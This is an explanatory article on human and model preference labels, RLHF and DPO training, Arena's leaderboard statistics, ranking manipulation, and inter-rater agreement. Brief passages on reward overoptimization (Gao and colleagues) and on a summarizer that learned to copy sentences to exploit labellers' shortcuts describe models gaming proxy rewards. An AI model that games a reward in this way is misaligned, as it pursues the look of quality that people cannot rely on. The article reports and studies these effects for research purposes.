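# Human and machine preference labels for chat models: how reliable they are and how they affect training

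## What are gold and silver preference labels, and where are they used?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of chat models, the language models that answer users in conversation, collect many of these labels because most requests have no single correct reply to check an answer against. People also find it easier to compare answers than to score them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, so they asked them to pick the best answer instead. People supply some of the labels, and models supply the rest at lower cost. A gold label is the one a study treats as correct, ideally a human judgment, and a silver label is a model's substitute for it.

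Suppose a user asks why the leaves of their tomato plant are turning yellow. Answer A names overwatering and a lack of nitrogen as the most likely causes and explains how to tell them apart. Answer B is twice as long and lists nine causes without helping the user choose among them. A labeller, either a person or a model, picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label together form a preference pair, which developers can use in two different ways.

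### Ranking finished models

If A and B come from two finished models, the label counts as a vote. Evaluators gather votes over many prompts and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model's answer won. They can drop ties or count each as half a win, and the choice changes the win rate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human votes to rank OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on, in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. Many evaluators now ask a model judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade answers.

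A win rate describes one pairing. To place many models on one scale, evaluators use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a predicted win rate of 50%. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

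### Training a policy

If both answers come from a chat model that is still being trained, which the literature calls the policy, the label can be used to make the model more likely to give answers like A. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps that became the standard method. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers and the model learned to reproduce them word by word. The training set held about 13,000 prompts.

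The second step produced a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, which here compares answers instead of models. Its loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, it predicts that a labeller will pick A with probability σ(0.8), about 0.69.

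In the third step, the policy wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to produce higher-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although in this last step the reward model supplies silver judgments and no person reads the answers. A penalty with strength β keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

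Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is the reference model reweighted by the reward, $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\bigr]$$

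The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities that the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model assign to the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

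Take the tomato pair some way into training, with invented but plausible log-probabilities and β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| B | −51 | −50 | −1 |

The policy has moved towards A and away from B. The bracket equals 2 − (−1) = 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.55. The loss was log 2, about 0.69, at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical.

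If the labeller had wrongly picked B, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss 0.85. The size of the training step would also change, because DPO weights each pair by how strongly the policy's current ordering contradicts the label. That weight is σ(−0.3) = 0.43 for the correct label and σ(0.3) = 0.57 for the wrong one. Once a policy has begun to learn the right preference, a wrong label therefore produces a larger training step than a correct label on the same pair.

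In its original form, DPO is offline: the developer collects the pairs once and trains on that fixed set. In online training, the current policy keeps writing new answers for a labeller to compare. This takes more labels and engineering, but it keeps the labelled answers close to what the policy now writes. The benefit varies by task. Ziegler and colleagues tried both methods with human labels and found no real difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries, people preferred the online model's output on about 65% of articles, but results varied widely between training runs, and the team could not afford to repeat them.

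### Where the words come from

The terms "gold" and "silver" are older than chat models. In language processing, a gold standard corpus is a collection of texts in which people have marked, for example, every gene name. Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard*, noted that such corpora take so much effort to make that they are limited to a few thousand documents. Their project instead built a silver standard by having four automatic systems mark up biomedical abstracts and keeping each annotation that at least two systems agreed on. This produced 1.1 million annotations over 100,000 abstracts. Two systems trained on this silver corpus then matched it better than any other entrant did. Their scores alone don't show whether they annotated the texts correctly or reproduced errors in the silver corpus.

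Silver labels can also be corrected to make gold ones. For *ChEMU 2020*, a corpus of chemical patents, a program first mapped database records onto the texts. Two chemists then independently corrected the result, and a third settled their disagreements. Work on preferences has kept these terms. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for instance, calls its human-verified pairs gold and its model-labelled pairs silver.

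The analogy is loose because judging which of two answers is better depends partly on who is reading. Whether a word names a gene is mostly a matter of fact, so two chemists who disagree can consult a third.

### Three things that studies call gold

The most direct gold labels are human judgments, which take several forms. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that their labels express the preferences of a particular group, mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether assistants apply a user's remembered preferences in suitable settings. After trials in which language models labelled context-dependent cases inconsistently, it used three human annotators per item and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This gives clean labels, but a judge's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on the contested cases that were removed.

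A finding based on human judgments can reverse under a different gold standard. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer on 60,000 human labels, and for 97% of Reddit posts, people preferred its summary to that of a conventionally trained model. But it scored lower than the conventional model, 11.2 against 11.9, on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

ROUGE belongs to the second kind of gold, a known scoring function. Researchers like such functions because they are free, repeatable and exact. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) even used a count of distinct nouns. With a known function, researchers can also estimate the best attainable policy and measure how far training fell short of it. But results from such functions are hard to carry over to people. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as a mock labeller that always chose the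 more positive text. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, training on its choices worked nearly as well as training on the classifier directly. With human labellers, models trained on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as those trained on 20,000. The two experiments differed in more than the labeller, so the counts are not directly comparable. A head-to-head test gives clearer evidence of a difference. When asked which continuation was more positive and happy, people preferred the model trained on human labels to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time.

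The third kind uses a strong model in place of people. Rafailov and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human volunteers compare summaries by a DPO policy with summaries by a PPO policy. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked simply for the better summary, and 54% when the request also asked for concision. The 47% is close enough to an even split that it may not show a real preference for PPO, but it also doesn't show that people favoured DPO.

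Labels that stand in for human judgment sometimes match it better on overall win rates than on individual pairs. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of three language models as its gold label. On 100 prompts, the vote gave one model a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%, but the vote and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. The win rates were close because the disagreements nearly cancelled out. Such labels may be good enough for ranking two models, but training a policy on those pairs would include all 26 mismatches.

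Much of the research on training relies on such stand-ins because it needs more labels than researchers can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a fixed reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs and always preferred the answer it scored higher, which made it more consistent than people are. They warned that reward models tend to resemble one another, so one may learn to imitate another more easily than it would learn to imitate people. They also noted that their set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold judge trained on Reddit votes and said that it does not measure quality as judged by people.

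### Random and systematic errors

Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the silver label matches the gold label, and the noise rate is one minus that share. Two labellers with the same noise rate can harm training to very different degrees, depending on which pairs they mislabel.

An error is random if its probability doesn't depend on what the answers contain. If a judge flips one label in five at random, a model that truly wins 60% of its comparisons will appear to win 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The model still leads, though by less, and more comparisons will make the lead clear. Random errors have a similar effect in training. If repeated labels on the tomato pair favour A four times in five, the DPO loss is lowest where σ of the margin equals 0.8, which is a margin of about 1.4. The policy still learns to favour A, but less strongly than it would from clean labels.

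Theories of learning from preferences usually treat human disagreement as a real difference in preference rather than an error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes, and then questions, an idealized setting in which each label is a random draw from a population where a fixed share prefers response A. In that setting, a dissenting label is not a mistake, and enough labels will recover the share.

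Systematic errors follow some feature of the answers, such as length or authorship. Chen and colleagues model a judge's score for an answer as its true quality plus a bias. The judge then picks its own answer over a rival's with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, δ is the true quality of its own answer minus that of the rival's, and b is its bias toward its own answer. If its own answer is worse, with δ = −0.5, and b = 1, an unbiased judge would choose that answer 38% of the time, but this judge chooses it 62% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same judge would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

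The difference also appears in training. Gao and colleagues modeled a reward model's score as the gold score plus independent noise. Under the simple assumption of normal distributions, the gold score keeps rising as the policy is trained to increase the reward model's score, but more slowly than that score. It rises half as fast when the noise varies as much as the gold score. In their experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, which independent noise of that kind cannot cause. They attributed most of the fall to the policy drifting into answers unlike any the reward model had learned from, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true.

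People make systematic errors as well. The summarizer that Ziegler and colleagues trained had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from its source. Labellers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and the researchers suspected that many judged accuracy by checking whether a summary was copied, since this is quick to check and copied summaries are usually accurate. A majority of three labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts. Majority voting did not remove the error because the labellers shared the shortcut.

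A high rate of agreement doesn't rule out such errors either. When GPT-4 compared DPO and PPO summaries, it matched people's choices on 70% of pairs with the plain prompt and 67% with the prompt that asked for concision, a difference too small to mean much. Yet the win rate was 11 points below the human figure with the plain prompt and only 4 points below with the other. Rafailov and colleagues had added the request for concision because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

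## How do people compare chat models?

When people compare two chat models, the win rate depends on whose prompts the evaluator uses, what the rater can see, and how ties are counted.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose an evaluator gives the tomato question to two finished models. The evaluator hides the models' names, since a rater who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may judge the company instead of the answer. On Arena, a public site where anyone can compare chat models, users see the names only after voting, and Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. Some users find out earlier by asking the models who they are. Arena discards those conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

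The evaluator also decides at random which answer appears on the left. Suppose raters pick the left answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, and a model would win 60% of its comparisons without this bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that model wins 69% of the time from the left and 50% from the right. Random placement averages these to 59.6%, which is close to the unbiased rate. If the model always appeared on the right, it would look no better than its rival.

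In May 2026, Arena found a bias of this kind in comparisons that it had begun inserting into ordinary one-model chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects along with the ratings, so that neither counts towards any model's score.

Raters need some idea of what "better" means. Arena lets its users decide this for themselves, so their votes reflect whatever they care about, but the evaluator can't tell whether a model won on accuracy, tone or layout. Paid raters usually work from written instructions, which make the standard more uniform and can help raters agree. But instructions can omit things that matter. The labellers in the summarization study by Ziegler and colleagues had no guidance on copying, and they favoured summaries that copied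 from the source text.

Most evaluators let raters declare a tie. A tie may mean that the models are equally good, but it may also mean that the question was too easy to separate them. If a model has $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $N$ comparisons, and each tie counts as half a win, the win rate and its standard error are

$$\hat p = \frac{W + T/2}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{W + T/4}{N} - \hat p^{\,2}\right)}$$

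If a model has 430 wins, 370 losses and 200 ties, and each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 53.0%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Dropping the ties raises the win rate to 430/800, or 53.8%, and the standard error to 1.8 points. The strength of the evidence stays the same, because the model is about 2.1 standard errors above an even split either way.

Both calculations assume that the votes are independent. Fifty votes from one user carry less information than one vote each from fifty users. When raters or prompts recur, the evaluator should estimate the error from the variation between raters or prompts. Otherwise the estimate will be too small.

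### Where the prompts come from

A chat task is realistic if the person asking wants the answer, writes the question in their own words with whatever context they have, and judges the reply by whether it helps. Live questions come closest to this because the person who asks also votes.

Even live traffic includes many prompts that don't reflect ordinary use. Arena limits how many copies it keeps of frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Other prompts ask a text model to draw a picture. Arena classes only about a third of its prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level. Comparisons made inside ordinary chats, which have counted towards the rankings since May 2026, include the earlier conversation and contain more long queries, coding and difficult requests.

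Live voting also has a limit that better filtering cannot remove, because users vote before trying the advice. A user who asks about a plant's yellow leaves, for example, votes for the remedy that seems better on reading, and some mistakes only show up later.

Logged conversations let an evaluator reuse real questions. Arena (then called LMArena) released 140,000 text conversations in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Anyone can test new models on these prompts and give every model the same ones. But the test is less realistic after the first turn, because the user's second message responded to an answer that the new model never gave. The rater is also usually not the original user and has to guess what that user wanted.

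Written test sets give evaluators the most control. MT-Bench, for example, uses carefully written prompts and expert annotators. The writers can include rare but important cases, and every model answers the same prompts, so none benefits from easier questions. But the mix of tasks reflects what the writers thought worth asking, and developers can tune their models to a fixed set. A company choosing a model for its own customers will probably learn more from a sample of their logged questions than from any public test set.

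### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by students at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. The site later became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026). He also reported annualized revenue of $100 million from a paid evaluation service. Its customers include AI developers, so Arena earns money from companies that it ranks.

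The vote total covers the whole platform, including votes on images and video. Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of 22 November used 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507.

Each vote enters a Bradley-Terry fit, which finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. In the version of the fit that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, a tie counts as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote counts as two wins or two losses. Arena then stretches the scores to the range used in chess, which Arena calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". On the chess scale, a model rated $R_A$ beats one rated $R_B$ with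 probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 would correspond to a gap of about 300 points. The gaps at the top of Arena's current list are far smaller. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, is 34 points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth, so it is predicted to win 55% of decisive votes between the two. It is predicted to win 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305.

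Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Neon by 15 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a lead at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs the 2.16-point excess over 50% to equal about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of a near-even split over $n$ decisive votes is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{0.0216}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}200$$

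If a fifth of votes are ties, the evaluator has to collect about 5,250 votes. Detecting the 7-point gap between first and second place takes about 19,000 decisive votes.

These figures assume that every vote compares the two models directly. On Arena, most of the information about a pair comes from votes comparing each model with other models. This method needs more votes because both ratings are then uncertain. Even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly and all the models were close in strength, detecting a 15-point gap this way would take about 8,400 decisive votes for each model.

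New entries often have fewer votes. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the leaderboard for the first week of September 2026. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 points, a margin of ±5 and 27,189 votes. Claude Fable 5.1 entered in third place with 1,504 points, but its margin was ±11 because it had only 2,906 votes.

To show this uncertainty, Arena reports a rank spread beside each model's rank. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed the model's lower limit. Claude Fable 5's lower limit was 1,502, and five of the models below it had upper limits above that, so its spread ran from first to at least sixth. This rule is cautious because two models with margins of ±5 must be more than 10 points apart for their intervals not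 to overlap, although a direct test of the difference would need a gap of only about 7.

When a model has few votes, its rank spread can cover much of the leaderboard. On an LMArena *Text Arena* (2025) leaderboard with 52,096 votes in total, the first-place model had 179 votes, a margin of ±47 points and a rank spread from 1 to 38.

Arena also corrects for how often each model appears, because new models have had less time to collect votes and retired models no longer collect any. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to common comparisons and more to rare ones when calculating scores. This widens the margins of error, which produces more ties.

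### Adjusting for style

Voters respond to the look of an answer as well as its content. In 2024 the Arena team began to estimate the two effects separately, a method described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Each $z_k$ measures how the two answers differ in one feature, either length or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. The fit estimates both the weights $\gamma_k$ and the scores from the same votes. The difference in length is divided by the sum of the two lengths, then rescaled. A gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

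Length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If the rescaling sets each feature's standard deviation to one, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's will win about 56% of the time. That advantage is larger than first place's over fifteenth today.

The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

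The adjusted ranking does not measure substance alone. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and can also make it more useful, and the regression may attribute some of that usefulness to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it planned randomized trials to settle it. The choice of features is also debatable. Arena's later version, called sentiment control, added emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025, Arena returned to the unadjusted formula for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Length also sways many model judges, so replacing the voters with a model would not remove the problem.

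### How stable are the rankings?

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a set of 57,000, was enough to replace the top model on Chatbot Arena. Because they recomputed the ranking each time, the changes they found are certain. However, the search can miss smaller sets of votes, so a ranking may still be fragile even if the search finds no way to change its leader.

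*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the test to reversing votes and adding new ones, and included sports results for comparison. The table shows how many well-chosen changes the paper's search needed to replace the leader.

| Data | Comparisons | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
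| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench, expert annotators | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 (0.01%) |

MT-Bench was much more robust than Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern and thought it was probably due to MT-Bench's expert annotators and careful prompts. The basketball row suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because basketball scores don't depend on how carefully people vote, yet removing 24 of 109,892 games changed the top team. A narrow lead is fragile however good the judges are, and Huang and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

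These are worst cases, in which someone picks the votes that matter most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made up to 30 changes at random, the overall order barely moved. In a stricter test, the lower-ranked model had to end up ahead by more than the margins of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though several datasets still failed. Much of the fragility therefore comes from treating close ratings as a strict order, and readers can avoid a good part of it by treating models with overlapping margins of error as tied.

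Dishonest providers could also manipulate the rankings deliberately. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) examined how far they could raise a model's rank, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Dishonest votes, slanted prompts and extra entrants could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and together by up to 45. Gains of two or three places required less than 2% of the votes.

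They trace the weakness to the Bradley-Terry formula itself, which in effect ranks models by Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate earns points for each candidate ranked below it. On a leaderboard, the equivalent of those points is a model's average chance of beating the others, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

The order of two models can flip when another model joins or leaves the list, even without any dishonesty. Suppose voters prefer model B to model A 55% of the time, so B ranks first. Then model C is added, and A beats it 90% of the time while B beats it 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%. A now ranks first, although voters still prefer B to A. Social choice theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives.

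The 45-place figure comes from a simulation on stored votes, not from an attack on the live site. Fleisig and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of their dataset. The same share of Arena's current text votes would be more than 900,000. Since September 2025, Arena has also filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns. The larger vote count and the filtering make manipulation harder, but a model's ranking still depends on the other entrants.

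### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed criticism of how Arena treats developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They analysed records covering 2 million battles (Arena's name for its comparisons) and 243 models.

Singh and colleagues' first criticism was that some companies could privately test many anonymous variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no such variants from academic laboratories.

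Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. The main disagreement is over how much. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that such numbers follow from a spread that the critics had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

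A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical variants. A margin of ±11 at about 3,000 votes implies a standard error of 5.6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equal models should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 13 points, too high by chance. But 11 points still exceeds the current gap between first and second place.

Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment on the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary chance variation, as Arena pointed out. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it may be real.

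If a tested variant's advantage is real, new votes won't erase it. Arena considers testing beneficial because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that it finds the variant that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best model for other uses. The Llama 4 case lends some support to that worry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its listed entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

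The second criticism was that Arena gave developers unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that open models made up 40.9% of its battles. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding these to the open-weight share gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

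They tested whether the data gives its recipients an advantage by training models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that a language model, not people, had judged those answers. The objection is fair, and the experiment doesn't measure how many rating points the data is worth on the live leaderboard. It does show that such data helps on Arena-like prompts, at least when a model is the judge. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

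The third charge was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source. Once Arena stops pairing a model with new ones, the model's rating relative to them depends on chains of older comparisons, which may have used different kinds of prompts.

Arena denied having a secret policy. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it said any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025. The original rules (LMSYS, 2024) did describe anonymous testing and let providers receive up to 20% of the votes.

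Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. But under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets providers test several variants privately and gives them conversation data from those tests.

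## How reliable are human preference labels?

A preference label records which of two answers one person preferred. Someone else might choose differently, and so might the same person on another day. Researchers usually measure reliability by having several people label the same pairs and counting how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, but frequent disagreement limits how much anyone can learn from a single label.

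### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs, and each must pick the left or the right answer.

| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks left | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks right | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 20 = 65 pairs, so their raw agreement is 65%. Some of that would happen even if neither had read the answers. Rater 1 picks left 60% of the time and rater 2 does so 65% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick left on 39% of pairs and both would pick right on 14%, which makes 53% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that the raters could have achieved above chance:

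$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.65 - 0.53}{1 - 0.53} \approx 0.26$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By convention, researchers call values above 0.2 fair, above 0.4 moderate and above 0.6 substantial.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each call 90% of answers acceptable, at random, will agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0. In pairwise comparisons with random placement, left and right win about equally often, so kappa is close to twice the raw agreement, minus one. The studies below also use Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and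 5.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy if every pair has one right answer. Suppose each rater finds it with probability $a$, independently of the other. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p_o - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 65% gives $a \approx 0.77$. The equation also has a second solution, 0.23, which describes raters who are usually wrong, and the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

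On these assumptions, a perfect judge would match a single rater's labels only 77% of the time, because the other 23% are mistakes. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it is right more often than they are. If two raters match on 65% of pairs, a judge that matches one rater on 70% would be right on about 87%. A perfect judge would match the majority vote of several raters more often than it matches a single rater. If each rater is right 77% of the time, a majority of three is right on 87% of pairs and a majority of five on 92%.

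Estimating labeler error from disagreement depends mostly on the assumption that each pair has one right answer. If 77% of people sincerely prefer one answer in every pair and 23% prefer the other, two people picked at random will agree 65% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake.

The calculation also treats all pairs as equally hard. If 30% of pairs are obvious and raters guess on the rest, they agree on 65% of pairs and are right on only 65%. Since difficulty nearly always varies, the 77% estimate of accuracy is probably too high. Raters' errors may not be independent either. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly, even when it is worse.

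### Measured agreement

For years the usual figure for agreement between annotators was 60 to 70%. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributed it to early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compared the choices of different paid online workers. Under the simple model, that range implies individual accuracy of 72 to 82%.

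Recent figures vary much more, mainly with the question raters have to answer. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on 56% of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.12. For dementia-care dialogues, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters compare 400 pairs and measured a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters only had to decide whether an answer violated a written rubric in one named way, and they agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

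UPHELD, described in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), is a much larger study of disagreement in ordinary conversation. The three researchers, who all work at the freelancing company Upwork, used it to hire professional writers, who wrote dialogues such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe or an adviser helping a student choose a major. At each turn, the researchers hid the next line and had a language model write a replacement. Five raters then saw the conversation so far and both lines, without knowing where either line came from. They scored how closely the lines matched in content and in style, and whether the replacement was a reasonable way to continue. The study collected about 30,700 sets of five ratings.

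All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa between raters was 0.33. Unanimity is a strict test, because under the simple model, five raters who agree in pairs 65% of the time would all agree on only 28% of two-way choices. The raters agreed most on two kinds of control item, random replies and light rewordings of the original line, which suggests that they were paying attention and that the other items were harder to judge.

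Subasic and colleagues then compared model judges' answers with the score that received the most votes. One judge gave scores from 1 to 5 and another answered yes or no.

| Votes for the winning score | Human raters | Judge scoring 1–5 | Yes-or-no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Both judges did better where people agreed more, partly because the gold label is less stable when people disagree. When the winning score has two votes out of five, a different panel might well have chosen another score, so a judge that misses it has not necessarily judged badly. Item difficulty probably contributes too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in studies where people and models sorted texts into categories, models tended to disagree with one another on the same texts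 that people disagreed on.

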